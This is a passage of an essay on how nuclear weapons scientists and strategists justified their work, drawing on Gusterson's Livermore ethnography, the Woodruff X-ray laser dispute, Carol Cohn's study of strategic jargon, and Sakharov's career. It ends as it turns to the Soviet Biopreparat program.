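The first was the Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons information and was granted only after government investigators had looked into a recruit's life. Gusterson treats this as a rite of passage, because those who passed joined a select group. He admits that people applied the secrecy rules unevenly, but in another passage, posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, he argues that secrecy generally made scientists into a privileged and rather isolated elite, encouraged loyalty to the group, and led them to watch their own behavior. *Inside the Bomb Factory*, Paul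 Loeb's 1997 review of the book in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of scientists staying away from peace activists' meetings. Staying away made designers less likely to come to like an opponent, as Gusterson had come to like Ramos.

Secrecy also affected the scientists' home lives. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Wives called themselves "science widows" because their husbands worked such long hours on something they couldn't discuss. Secrecy also made leaving harder, since designers who applied for jobs elsewhere might be unable to show employers what they had done. Gusterson said they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defense. This gave them a reason to stay whether or not deterrence worked.

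Newcomers learned to design weapons as apprentices to experienced designers, and finished their training when they got a nuclear test of their own. Designers proposed competing ideas, such as a smaller bomb or one that got a bigger explosion from less plutonium, and review committees chose a few for testing. A designer whose idea was chosen might spend 18 months preparing the test. In the last weeks some worked 80 hours a week and slept on cots in their offices.

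The team then went to the Nevada test site, where they lowered the bomb down a deep hole with instruments that had to record the explosion before it destroyed them. Workers filled in the hole to keep the radiation underground. The designers watched needles flicker on screens in a control room, and usually within hours the ground above the explosion collapsed into a crater. Afterwards people felt let down, as if something had gone out of their lives, and some designers still went back to look at their craters. Gusterson told Caldicott that by the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million and the country ran about eighteen a year.

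### Tests and the feeling of control

A nuclear test showed designers whether they understood the physics. Gusterson thinks it also reassured them. A designer predicted how large the explosion would be, saw the prediction come true, and concluded that competent people could control nuclear weapons. Gusterson argues that this confidence spread from the bomb to deterrence, the policy of threatening to use it, which also seemed safe as long as experts handled it properly. He calls the test a "symbolic simulation" of "the system of deterrence itself."

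If he is right, the scientists drew a conclusion that the tests could not support. A successful test shows that a bomb will explode as its designers expect. Whether deterrence works depends on what leaders believe during a crisis, how well warning systems work, and luck, none of which the Nevada tests measured.

But it is hard to know whether Gusterson is right. He told Dreifus that the scientists convinced themselves "at a deep unconscious level," but added that scientists also just like to do experiments. The end of American testing in 1992 offers a rough check. If tests had kept up the scientists' confidence in deterrence, the scientists should have become more uneasy about the weapons once testing stopped. Gusterson did find anxiety, but much of it was about their jobs. People talked about being thrown away, and one man put a sign on his door saying "Will work for food." The worry eased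 when the Clinton administration agreed to pay for expensive machines to simulate parts of a test. Older designers still said that nothing could replace a real test, perhaps because testing had formed them, or because they knew from experience what could go wrong.

Gusterson compares three scientists who had seen nuclear explosions above ground. The first called his "interesting" and "a very spectacular result." The second called it "just stunning," but also felt a physical heaviness and had misgivings about his work from then on. The third, who was just as far from a smaller explosion, crouched in terror and wet himself. He could discuss weapons as technically as anyone, but he eventually stopped working on them. Gusterson believes that designers need to think abstractly about the people under their bombs, and that the third man could no longer do this once he had felt how vulnerable his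 own body was.

Three people are too few to establish that, and they may just have had different temperaments. But a 1963 treaty had moved American tests underground, so designers hired after that saw only instrument needles and a crater, and never had the experience that made the third man leave. Some regretted missing it. Kirkus Reviews quotes a hydrogen bomb designer at Los Alamos who said he would love to see a test above ground.

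### Whether the laboratory changed people or chose them

People arrived at the laboratory with different politics and motives and came to share an attitude to the weapons, which supports Gusterson's view that the laboratory shaped its scientists. But the laboratory also lost people who didn't fit, such as the third witness, and was selective about whom it promoted. Hugh DeWitt had been a theoretical physicist at Livermore since 1957, though he had never designed a weapon. In a 1989 article, *At Peace With the Bomb*, he wrote that staff who did not share the managers' view of the Soviet Union as a permanent threat never reached high positions.

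Gusterson himself may be the best evidence of socialization. He arrived with nightmares about nuclear war, but over time he absorbed the scientists' ease and the nightmares stopped. He had not been hired for his views, had no clearance, and had not served an apprenticeship or taken part in a nuclear test, so spending years among people who weren't afraid was apparently enough. But the Cold War also ended in those years, which calmed many people who had never been to Livermore. He also kept many of his political opinions, and in 2008 he was still criticizing the United States for keeping its huge stockpile.

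### Paul Brown's defense

Livermore physicist Paul Brown (1989) argued in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research*, a paper for a Washington conference on the ethics of military research, that the purpose of his work was to avoid war. Weapons could "buy time," as a colleague put it, for politicians to resolve the conflict with the Soviet Union, which he didn't expect technology to do. He thought the world would become less stable if the laboratories stopped.

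Brown distinguished two kinds of deterrence. *Minimum deterrence* requires only enough weapons to devastate an attacker, which former defense secretary Robert McNamara put at five hundred at most. Under *dynamic deterrence*, which Brown preferred, a country tries to deter every level of war and keeps modernizing its weapons as its enemy's forces change. He said this was the laboratories' role. Minimum deterrence would eventually leave a design laboratory with little to design, while dynamic deterrence would keep requiring new warheads. Weapons designers therefore have more reason to prefer dynamic deterrence, though that doesn't make Brown wrong.

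His main evidence was that deterrence had worked for 43 years, and he said each further year without a major war strengthened it. Those years are evidence against a high risk of nuclear war, because at 10 percent a year the world would have had only about a 1 percent chance of getting through them. But at 1 percent a year the chance would have been about 65 percent, so the record is also consistent with a policy that would probably fail within a century.

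Brown also argued that elected governments should decide which weapons to build. He quoted Bryan Hehir, a Catholic priest who had helped write the American bishops' 1983 letter on war and peace. Hehir expected laboratories to push new technology, since that was their purpose, and wanted politicians to listen and then decide on other grounds. In Bandura's terms, leaving the decision to politicians is displacement of responsibility, but it is also how democracies are supposed to control their armed forces. Brown still thought scientists had a duty to speak up when a new weapon would make war more likely, such as missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. He also pointed out that voters had chosen a strong defense, but conceded that this was a "more populist than an ethical" justification.

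### Protest at the gates

In 1982, police arrested more than 1,200 of about 3,000 protesters at a demonstration outside the laboratory. By 1989, Brown wrote, demonstrations rarely drew even 100 people. He said they were a good thing because passing the protesters made him and his colleagues think harder about the ethics of their work, which strengthened their convictions.

This is plausible, because someone who faces the same accusation every few months will work out an answer and probably believe it more firmly each time. But Brown could observe the effect only on people who stayed. A colleague whom the protesters had persuaded would have left, and might not have said why. The protests also affected the institution. In his dissertation, *Testing times*, Gusterson concludes that the antinuclear movement, together with Gorbachev's reforms and a decade of scandals, left the laboratory weaker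 by the end of the 1980s.

Brown had more hope for private discussion. In the mid-1980s several Catholic scientists at Livermore persuaded the bishop of Oakland to hold meetings where weapons scientists, clergy, academics and pacifists could discuss deterrence without the press. Brown said people at first suspected each other's motives and talked past one another. He said they gradually began to give direct answers, but he did not report anyone changing their mind.

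### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Brown claimed that scientists at Livermore could disagree freely with the government and with each other, and he had good examples. While the laboratory was developing the warhead for the MX missile, its analysts told a presidential commission that every proposed way of basing the missile was flawed. Ray Kidder, an internal critic, thought the laboratory was obstructing a test ban. In 1987 it let him study whether existing warheads would stay reliable without further tests. Brown, who disagreed with Kidder, helped write the laboratory's own study of the question.

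His hardest case was Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons program. The program was developing the X-ray laser, which would use a nuclear explosion in space to power beams that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The laser was an important part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program, which many university physicists were refusing to work on.

In December 1983 Edward Teller, a co-founder of Livermore, wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff disagreed and drafted a letter saying that many questions about the physics remained open. The director, Roger Batzel, said he would prefer that Woodruff not send it. According to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, Batzel explained that Keyworth was a physicist himself and knew Teller to be a "technical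 optimist."

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a more powerful version of the laser. He said a single module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had tried the concept in a nuclear test. In a draft reply, Woodruff called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it, partly because it discussed funding, and suggested he talk to Nitze instead. Woodruff talked to Nitze for about two hours but left nothing in writing. He never got to give his view to the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller, or to the CIA director, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed. In October 1985 he resigned as head of the program.

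The dispute became public two years later, when a group of scientists who mostly opposed missile defense released a grievance Woodruff had filed with the university. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), Woodruff wrote that staying would have lent his credibility to Teller's and Wood's claims. He also accused Batzel of downgrading him to an entry-level post and barring him from assignments that would make him visible. A university official called the dispute a valid difference of opinion.

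The GAO found that Woodruff's own side had made claims similar to most of those he objected to. Woodruff had protested when Teller said that three measurements from a test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, but three weeks later he himself described two of the three as being in "excellent quantitative agreement." However, the GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard without checking whether they were correct, so its report shows that optimism was widespread at Livermore, but not that it was justified. In *UC Berkeley*, an essay openly hostile to the laboratory that draws on the papers of its faculty critics, Hardman (2016) says five of the eight scientists interviewed later complained that the GAO had misrepresented them. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported that the agency refused to retract its conclusion.

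The week after the GAO report came out, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore. He said he favored free expression inside the laboratory, but not scientists taking opposite sides in public if doing so would damage it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. He added, "I put my money on Dr. Teller." By then Woodruff was leading the laboratory's work on verifying arms treaties. He had put his house up for sale in case he had to leave, and he later moved to Los Alamos.

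Brown's account was therefore partly right. Livermore tolerated dissent, but dissenters' careers suffered. Brown acknowledged that Woodruff was right to be concerned and had put a very promising career in jeopardy. DeWitt, who had publicly criticized the laboratory since the 1970s, kept his job but said that being a critic had not done much for his career.

The affair is a bigger problem for Brown's argument that scientists can leave the decisions to elected governments. That works only if the people deciding get accurate advice, and at least two senior officials heard the optimistic account of the laser without hearing Woodruff's. One of the Energy Department's investigators found that officials who had received the claims did not feel misled, but this isn't very reassuring, because officials who had been misled without realizing it would have said the same.

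Woodruff's reason for resigning controlled his conduct. He believed he was responsible for accurate reports about his program, and he gave up a senior job when he thought he could no longer ensure them. He still supported research on the X-ray laser. His professional identity led him to resign over exaggeration, but it did not change his position on building nuclear weapons.

### Denial, silence or a shared ethic

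The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that believing nobody would ever use nuclear weapons was a form of denial. Deterrence theory partly supports him. Brown quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye's point that weapons deter nobody if everyone is certain they will stay in storage. A designer who is completely sure that nobody will use his bomb has therefore misunderstood his own justification, or is avoiding part of it. But Brown plainly knew this. He also quotes Nye's complaint about critics who diagnose their opponents with "nuclearism," Lifton's term for an almost religious faith in the weapons, instead of answering their arguments. Calling a belief denial assumes that it is false, and the diagnosis is very hard to disprove because a calm scientist can look like someone suppressing fear.

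Debra Rosenthal, a political scientist, interviewed staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, a weapons engineering laboratory in New Mexico. In her 1990 book *At the Heart of the Bomb*, she wrote that people never discussed the ethics of their work. Many were not even sure whether they worked on weapons. In extracts in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*, three members of a small group at Sandia who did the same experiments disagree about how much of their work was for weapons. The technician thought three-quarters of it was, a newly hired physicist thought about 5 percent was, and an older colleague insisted it was all basic research. One engineer argued that the man who delivered the laboratory's mail was also responsible for the bomb.

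Another engineer told Rosenthal that somebody had to make the bombs, so she might as well do it properly. Then the engineer stopped and said, "That's probably a cop-out." Rosenthal also thought the designers' famous culture was empty. According to further extracts in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Work Atmosphere*, designers told her how important their culture was, but the only rule they could name was not to delay a scheduled test.

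Gusterson disagreed with both of them. He thought weapons scientists had a coherent ethic, based on deterrence, and that they learned it from their community much as they learned to design bombs. DeWitt's account of Livermore fits this fairly well. He wrote that most of his colleagues would say they worked on nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them, and that they considered this enough to justify their careers. But he also said that they gave little thought to how anyone might use the weapons, and did not worry about it.

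Gusterson and Rosenthal disagree partly because they studied different groups. Gusterson concentrated on Livermore's weapons scientists, who could hardly doubt what they were making. Rosenthal also talked to people who worked on microchips, reactor safety and nuclear waste, who could more easily persuade themselves that the bomb was not their concern. The silence Rosenthal found is also compatible with the ethic Gusterson described. When a community has settled on an answer, its members have little reason to discuss the question. That would explain why designers could defend deterrence when an anthropologist asked but seldom brought it up among themselves. It would also mean that the people who relied on the ethic did not scrutinize it much.

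Rosenthal did find people who acted on their doubts. One young Sandia engineer, bored and depressed in his job, turned down what he called a dream job when he realized that the research would be used in bombs. Neither denial nor a shared ethic explains him very well, since he had stayed at the laboratory but would not do research for bombs.

### Loeb's objection

Loeb admired Gusterson's sympathy for the scientists but thought it had led him to avoid the main question. Gusterson described the scientists and protesters as having competing "regimes of truth," a phrase from the philosopher Michel Foucault, and seemed unwilling to say whether either side was right. Loeb strongly believed the weapons scientists were wrong, though he accepted that they might be right. He said a writer who only describes how each side came to its beliefs is ignoring the issue.

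Gusterson's restraint was useful in the field, since people talk more openly to someone who isn't judging them. It also avoids the common mistake of concluding that deterrence fails because a laboratory taught its scientists to believe in it. Students learn chemistry from chemists, and that doesn't make chemistry false. But Loeb is right that the ethnography leaves some questions open. Whether a test ban would make old warheads unreliable, or whether the X-ray laser was ready for engineering, didn't depend on anyone's culture.

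Brown had claimed that weapons scientists thought about policy far more than the general public did. But Gusterson told Caldicott that around 1990 most people he met in the laboratories did not know about Article 6 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and disarming. One warhead designer told him that the United States had made no such commitment. Gusterson was so angry that he photocopied the treaty and mailed it to the designer.

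## Nuclear strategists in 1984 and 1985: how expert language changed what could be said

The theory of deterrence that Livermore's designers relied on came mostly from outside the laboratories. Mathematicians, economists and a few political scientists had developed it after the war. By the 1980s their successors, known as "defense intellectuals," moved between universities, think tanks and government posts, working out how many nuclear weapons the United States needed and where to aim them.

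Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar who thought American nuclear policy badly misguided, met nuclear strategists three years before Gusterson moved to Livermore. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week university workshop where well-known strategists taught their subject. The university's center for defense technology and arms control then invited her to stay, and she spent the next year there as a participant observer, going to lectures, talking with analysts, and interviewing graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

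In *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, the shorter of her two 1987 articles about that year, Cohn wrote that insanity and evil were tempting but inadequate explanations for the nuclear situation. She wanted to know how "sane men of goodwill" could do such work. Like Gusterson, she found that she liked many of them. The longer article, *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987), divides her experience into four stages: listening, learning to speak the language, dialogue, and terror. She named the language "technostrategic" because its speakers reasoned about strategy with engineers' tools, such as mathematical models and systems analysis.

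### "Clean bombs" and "countervalue attacks"

At first Cohn mostly noticed how bland the words were. A "clean bomb", for example, gets most of its energy from fusion, so it releases more energy as blast and less as radiation. Cohn objected that the name implies that radiation is the only dirty part of killing people. In 1956 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had even called hydrogen bomb tests important from a humanitarian point of view because of the reduced fallout, though the bombs were about 1,000 times as powerful as the ones dropped on Japan.

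A "countervalue attack" destroys what the enemy values, mainly cities, while a "counterforce attack" targets weapons and command centers. Strategists described a very accurate counterforce attack as "surgically clean," although government estimates of the deaths ranged from 2 million to 50 million. Other terms were cozy. Submarine crews called the compartment where the missiles stood "the Christmas tree farm," and the president's annual memorandum on which weapons to build was "the shopping list." The language also included a great deal of sexual imagery, but Cohn warned against inferring the strategists' motives from it, since it came from the wider culture.

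She later decided that the choice of words mattered less than what the strategists were counting. Her best example is a 1985 magazine article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer about a proposal to limit both superpowers to single-warhead missiles. Destroying a missile in its silo takes about two warheads, so an attacker who fired 200 of these missiles would destroy only 100. Krauthammer concluded that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed." If each missile carried ten warheads instead, it could destroy five enemy missiles, and both sides would have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

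Cohn pointed out that in the single-warhead case, perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions would have devastated one country while the other was still untouched. The attacker is worse off only if one counts missiles and ignores people. Much of the vocabulary had the same focus on weapons. "Survivability" referred to weapons, "fratricide" meant one warhead destroying another from the same side, and dead people were "collateral damage."

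A strategist could fairly reply that the calculation is meant to save lives, because a government that would lose by striking first is less likely to strike. Cohn accepted that many strategists cared about people, but she thought their work could contradict their motives. The calculation assumes that leaders decide whether to start a nuclear war by comparing how many missiles each side would have left. Models of "limited nuclear war" assumed calm leaders who knew exactly what had hit them and could still communicate with their forces. If those assumptions are wrong, counting missiles may not protect anyone.

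### Learning to speak

Cohn then learned the acronyms and was surprised to find them fun. Nearly everyone she observed enjoyed talking this way, including the doves. Submarine-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) were "slick'ems," ground-launched ones were "glick'ems," and the NEACP, the plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, was "kneecap." Few strategists believed he would reach the plane in time, and she thought that joking about the plan let them keep discussing it when they might otherwise have rejected it.

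The more Cohn talked like this, the less nuclear war frightened her. Learning the terms took up her attention, and mastering them gave her a feeling of control, much as Gusterson thought successful tests did for weapons designers. She was also talking as someone who might use the weapons. To show the difference this made, she compared two descriptions of the aftermath of an attack. A Japanese writer, drawing on survivors' memories, described black, hairless, faceless figures screaming in the dust. An American general described the problem of keeping up communications in a "nuclear environment" with heavy jamming. Cohn argued that nobody could describe the survivors' scene in the general's vocabulary.

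By the third stage she wanted to ask more basic questions. Why did the United States need bombers and land-based missiles if nobody could find its submarines? Why did it plan around what the Soviets could do, but try so little to find out what they intended? She decided to ask in ordinary English, to see whether a well-informed person could join the debate that way. The men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded, however complex her questions were. She soon gave up and switched to terms such as "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements," and the same men gave her long, detailed answers.

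But now she had trouble raising her own concerns. The closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability," which meant a certain balance of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. If she asked whether the weapons really protected people, strategists would treat this as a valid but separate question outside their expertise, a form of moral compartmentalization that doesn't require secrecy.

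She felt what she called the terror when she realized she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. Once she got excited about a new military argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first. A day or two later she was appalled that she had needed a military argument at all. Another time, after much work, she concluded that two rival arms control proposals shared assumptions she rejected, then realized she had known this before she came.

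### Standing in the debate

Cohn claims in her articles that the language gives its speakers standing in the debate, that it hides harm from them, and that learning it changes what they believe. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Cohn's evidence is strongest on how language affected whether the strategists took a speaker seriously. She asked them informed questions first in ordinary English and later in their own jargon, and they reacted differently. This was close to an experiment, but not a controlled one, because the strategists had known her longer by the time she switched. We also have only her account of how they reacted.

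Other people have reported much the same thing. Hurlburt, Weingarten and colleagues (2019), in *The “Consensual Straitjacket”*, interviewed 23 women who had worked on American nuclear policy since the 1970s. The women named technical expertise most often as a trait necessary for success. Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense, said you had to master the technical details "before you could have an opinion." Christine Wormuth, who later held the same post, said people with good ideas but no technical fluency struggled more to be heard. Hurlburt and colleagues discussed early ideas for the project with Cohn, so their findings are not wholly independent of hers, but the women were describing their own careers in government.

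They also said vocabulary was not enough. One thought only people who had worked around the weapons could join the "nuclear priesthood," as insiders called the small group of recognized experts. Another said you needed 20 or 25 years of experience to raise your hand. The women found arms control offices more open to newcomers.

Even established experts who knew the language could lose standing by saying the wrong thing. In *The Language of Nuclear Weapons*, Francis retells a story from Cohn's later work about a strategist who mentioned the deaths a nuclear strike would cause and said he felt "like a woman."

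Experts can reasonably expect critics to have technical knowledge, because someone who doesn't know why submarines are hard to find can't say much about whether the country also needs bombers. But Cohn had that knowledge, and the strategists thought she didn't because they judged it by her vocabulary. Judging critics by their vocabulary could keep a dangerous program going without anyone having to defend it, because people with moral objections either stay outside the field, where experts ignore them, or learn to raise only the objections that experts recognize.

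### Hiding the harm

Cohn shows that the terms were bland, but not that the people using them had forgotten what they meant. One analyst told her wryly that the Air Force doesn't target people, "it targets shoe factories." The joke works only if the speaker knows there are people in the factories. Cohn also cites interviews by Steven Kull in which some strategists seemed aware that their models did not fit the real world. They said they kept using the models because "other people" believed in them, but could not say who those people were.

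Psychologists have found that euphemisms affect judgment. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues studied 1,906 Americans, who judged an act more favorably when it was described in softer terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture." Making the act less ambiguous weakened the effect but did not remove it. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, by Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), 38 people rated misconduct, such as a blood donor hiding his HIV status, as less severe when the wording was softer. The difference may be small. When 50 other people judged the same stories on a three-point scale of inappropriateness, the averages were 2.01 for the soft wording and 2.14 for the direct wording. The participants were also members of the public reading about strangers. A strategist knows exactly what a countervalue attack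 is, so the term should mislead him less.

Plain language doesn't always produce restraint either. In a survey experiment described in Political Violence at a Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, Americans were less willing to use nuclear weapons after learning what such attacks do to people. But *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on 2,957 Americans who had to choose between continuing a ground war against Iran, which the United States would win anyway, and a nuclear strike. The question stated that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians or, in other versions, 2 million. Many still chose the strike, and support was significant even when it would kill 2 million civilians and only 100 American soldiers were at risk. Stating the death toll may reduce support for a strike much less than describing the suffering does.

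Cohn would not have found this very surprising. She doubted that making planners say "mass murder" would change their thinking much, because the abstraction was in the models as well as the words. She also noticed that the language had led her to compare "good nukes" with "bad nukes" and to forget the option of having none. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* similarly found that people appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians may accept it as a lesser evil when the alternative would kill millions.

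### Changing belief

Cohn's evidence on belief is mostly about herself, and the change she describes was limited. She became less afraid, thought less about victims and forgot some of her objections, but she left the center still opposed to American nuclear policy and published a fierce critique of it. The interviews with graduate students could have shown whether training changed other people's opinions, but she reports very little from them. Some newcomers told her that the cold-blooded talk soon stopped bothering them. But a former Pentagon target analyst told her that plans for limited nuclear war were ridiculous, so fluency in the language had not made him accept the doctrine.

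The political scientist Paul Musgrave, in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, thinks Cohn reverses cause and effect. In his view, people are changed by wanting power and wanting to belong to the group, and their language changes as a result. Cohn's account partly supports him. She had read the strategic literature for several years before the workshop, but she says her thinking changed only once she was living among strategists. The workshop also offered luxurious rooms, a large honorarium and lecturers who recalled what they had told Kennedy. If Musgrave is right, changing the experts' vocabulary would accomplish little, and whom they spend their time with would matter more.

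### One observer at one center

Musgrave also objects that Cohn describes one person's experience of a small part of the nuclear world, and only in America. *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (Larkin 2025) provides a second case. Colleen Larkin read Cohn's article in 2016 as a 19-year-old student and took it as a dare to master the vocabulary. She became a nuclear scholar, the language stopped shocking her, and she sometimes caught herself getting frustrated with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon and went quiet. Reading Cohn's warning had not prevented this, though it may have influenced how she interpreted her own experience.

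Larkin is less critical of the strategists than Cohn was. She thinks some compartmentalization is probably necessary for anyone who works on nuclear war, and that the great majority of people in the field want to prevent one. She also defends the jargon up to a point, since every field has its own. Experts do need precise terms, and "countervalue" and "counterforce" mark the important difference between attacking cities and attacking military forces. One can test whether a term adds precision by replacing it with plain words and seeing what information is lost. Replacing "countervalue attack" with "attack on cities" loses little, and "low-fallout bomb" is more precise than "clean bomb." The same test would work on the vocabulary of AI staff.

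A bigger limitation for explaining why people build weapons is that Cohn studied strategists, who don't build them. She quotes bomb designers, but mostly from books, and she never watched any at work. She also thought the strategists' reasoning was usually a "gloss" on decisions that officials had made for other reasons.

The history of the MX missile suggests she had a point. One of the main arguments for it was that the Soviets could destroy America's existing Minuteman missiles in their silos. In 1983, after the government had failed for years to find a better place for the MX, a presidential commission recommended putting it in Minuteman silos anyway. The commission emphasized other benefits, such as demonstrating national will, and Reagan and then Congress accepted the plan. Those benefits may have been real, but the program continued without one of its main justifications, as one would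 expect if that justification was a rationalization.

Larkin says researchers still need to find out how sanitized language distorts decisions, and whether it makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. Her experience suggests that experts can at least talk about the victims, though not comfortably. The closest thing to a fistfight she has seen among nuclear policy professionals was over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange.

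## Soviet weapons scientists: the same argument from the other side

Livermore's designers and the nuclear strategists assumed that the Soviet Union would exploit any American weakness, and Soviet weapons scientists assumed the same about the United States. Scientists in both countries could therefore use the replacement argument, with the other country as the "someone worse".

Andrei Sakharov, who did more than almost anyone to give the Soviet Union a hydrogen bomb, made the same argument in defense of his American counterpart, Edward Teller. In a passage quoted in Fandom's *Andrei Sakharov*, he said American academics had been unfair to Teller for insisting on the bomb. He argued that if the United States had given it up, Soviet leaders would have seen either a trick or stupidity, and pressed on either way. This supports Teller's position fairly well, since Sakharov knew the Soviet program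 from inside. But he was guessing how Stalin would have reacted, and he was considering a one-sided American halt, not a treaty.

### Sakharov and the balance of power

Sakharov twice turned down invitations to leave pure physics. In June 1948 the authorities put him in a group designing a hydrogen bomb under his teacher, Igor Tamm. This time "nobody bothered to ask my consent," he wrote in his memoirs, quoted in sakharov.space's online biography *"The Installation" and The Hydrogen Bomb*. He soon believed in the work anyway. In an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books, he recalled having no doubt that a Soviet superweapon was vital to his country and to the world's balance of power. He knew the work was inhuman, but so was the war that had just ended. He had not fought in that war, and according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he felt like a soldier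 in this new scientific one.

In 1950 Sakharov moved to a secret town that the physicists called the Installation. He had an enormous salary by Soviet standards and half a comfortable cottage. Prisoners had built the town, and every morning columns of them passed his curtained windows, followed by guard dogs. When Stalin died in 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife praising him as a great and humane man, but was soon embarrassed to remember it. He later explained that he had put so much into the cause that he needed "to create an illusory world, to justify myself."

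This is close to the economists' model of people who adjust their later choices to make an earlier one look right. But Sakharov's illusions were about Stalin and the Soviet state. The United States really had tested a first hydrogen device nine months before the Soviet test of August 1953, so he could have been right that his government needed to keep up, even if he was badly wrong about that government.

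### Counting the victims of tests

During the 1955 test of a more powerful bomb, a dugout and a ceiling collapsed, killing a soldier and a small girl. At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast that their devices should always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, answered with an obscene joke whose point was that scientists should make the bombs and let others decide where to use them. Sakharov said he had already known this but had never felt it.

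In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, asked Sakharov for an article attacking the American "clean bomb," a term Cohn later objected to. The article was meant as propaganda, but Sakharov took it seriously. Even a clean bomb turns some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, which lasts for thousands of years and gets into everyone's body. The dose to each person is tiny, but Sakharov multiplied it by an assumed future population of 30 billion and by the estimated harm per unit of dose. He concluded that each megaton of explosive power would produce about 6,600 victims over 8,000 years.

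Sakharov's estimate has held up well. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, von Hippel (2022) scaled it up to all atmospheric tests and got about 3 million people seriously harmed. Modern figures range from 1.3 to 5.2 million. The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov's overestimate of population offset his underestimate of cancer risk. Both calculations assume that harm stays proportional to dose, however small the dose. Nobody can check this by counting cases, because the extra cancers would be too small a share of all cancers to detect.

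Teller published a book on the same subject in 1958. He estimated that fallout shortened the average life by about two days, a thousandth of the loss from smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. He and Sakharov may have agreed about the risk to any one person, but Teller compared that risk with others that people accept, while Sakharov added it up over everyone who would ever face it and felt responsible for the total. Sakharov wrote that a scientist's conscience should not distinguish between living people and those not yet born.

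### Objecting from inside

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, personally approved one of Sakharov's articles because he had just announced a halt to Soviet tests and wanted the Americans to look bad. When he ordered tests to resume later in 1958, Kurchatov went to Yalta to argue against it but failed. In July 1961, after another pause, Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists that testing would start again. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov was the only one who openly objected. At dinner afterwards, Khrushchev lectured the guests for half an hour about scientists meddling in politics.

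Sakharov then obeyed. He directed work on the most powerful bomb ever exploded, though he halved its power to reduce the harm. He worried that the military had no good way of delivering it, so he suggested one to a rear admiral, who was disgusted by the idea of killing so many people. Sakharov was ashamed and dropped the idea. This story comes only from his memoirs, and the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* warns that the idea was older than the bomb and wasn't his. It also suggests that he worked partly from inertia, as Rotblat thought many had at Los Alamos. In 1962, Khrushchev hugged him at a Kremlin banquet and thanked him for helping to prevent a war, according to the London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*.

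In September 1962 two rival Soviet laboratories had nearly identical bombs ready. Sakharov thought that testing both would double the number of victims without improving the country's defense. He offered to withdraw his own laboratory's bomb. When that failed, he telephoned the minister in charge and threatened to resign, and the minister replied that nobody was holding him by the throat. He reached Khrushchev by phone, but the ministry moved the test forward by several hours so he couldn't interfere. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept. He concluded that "you can't sit on two chairs at once."

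The American Institute of Physics explains well why this defeat affected Sakharov more than the earlier ones. When Khrushchev overruled him in 1961, Sakharov could suppose that Khrushchev knew something about foreign policy that he did not. But the 1962 test was a technical question in Sakharov's own field, and he knew the answer. It is much easier for scientists to hand responsibility to their superiors when they think those superiors know better.

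Yet Sakharov did not resign. He said he stayed partly because his presence might be decisive in some future crisis. Almost anyone in a weapons laboratory could say this, but Sakharov soon had some evidence for it. A colleague, Viktor Adamsky, suggested banning all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to monitor. Sakharov took the idea to the minister, which he could hardly have done if he had resigned, and in 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty along those lines. He may have made little difference, since President Eisenhower had proposed something similar years before and the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened the Soviet and American governments. In his essay, Sakharov claimed only that his initiative was possibly of help.

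Sakharov never quit. The authorities took him off secret work in 1968, after his long essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom spread through the underground press and then abroad. He became the country's best-known human rights campaigner and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. Even then he did not say that building the bomb had been wrong. He wrote that the balance of terror might have helped prevent a third world war, though he wasn't at all sure, and that at the time "the question didn't even arise."

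### Biopreparat and its cover stories

Sakharov always knew what he was making, and no treaty banned it. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969. Britain's draft provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it, according to slides on the program's history from CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland. As a result, neither country could easily check on the other.

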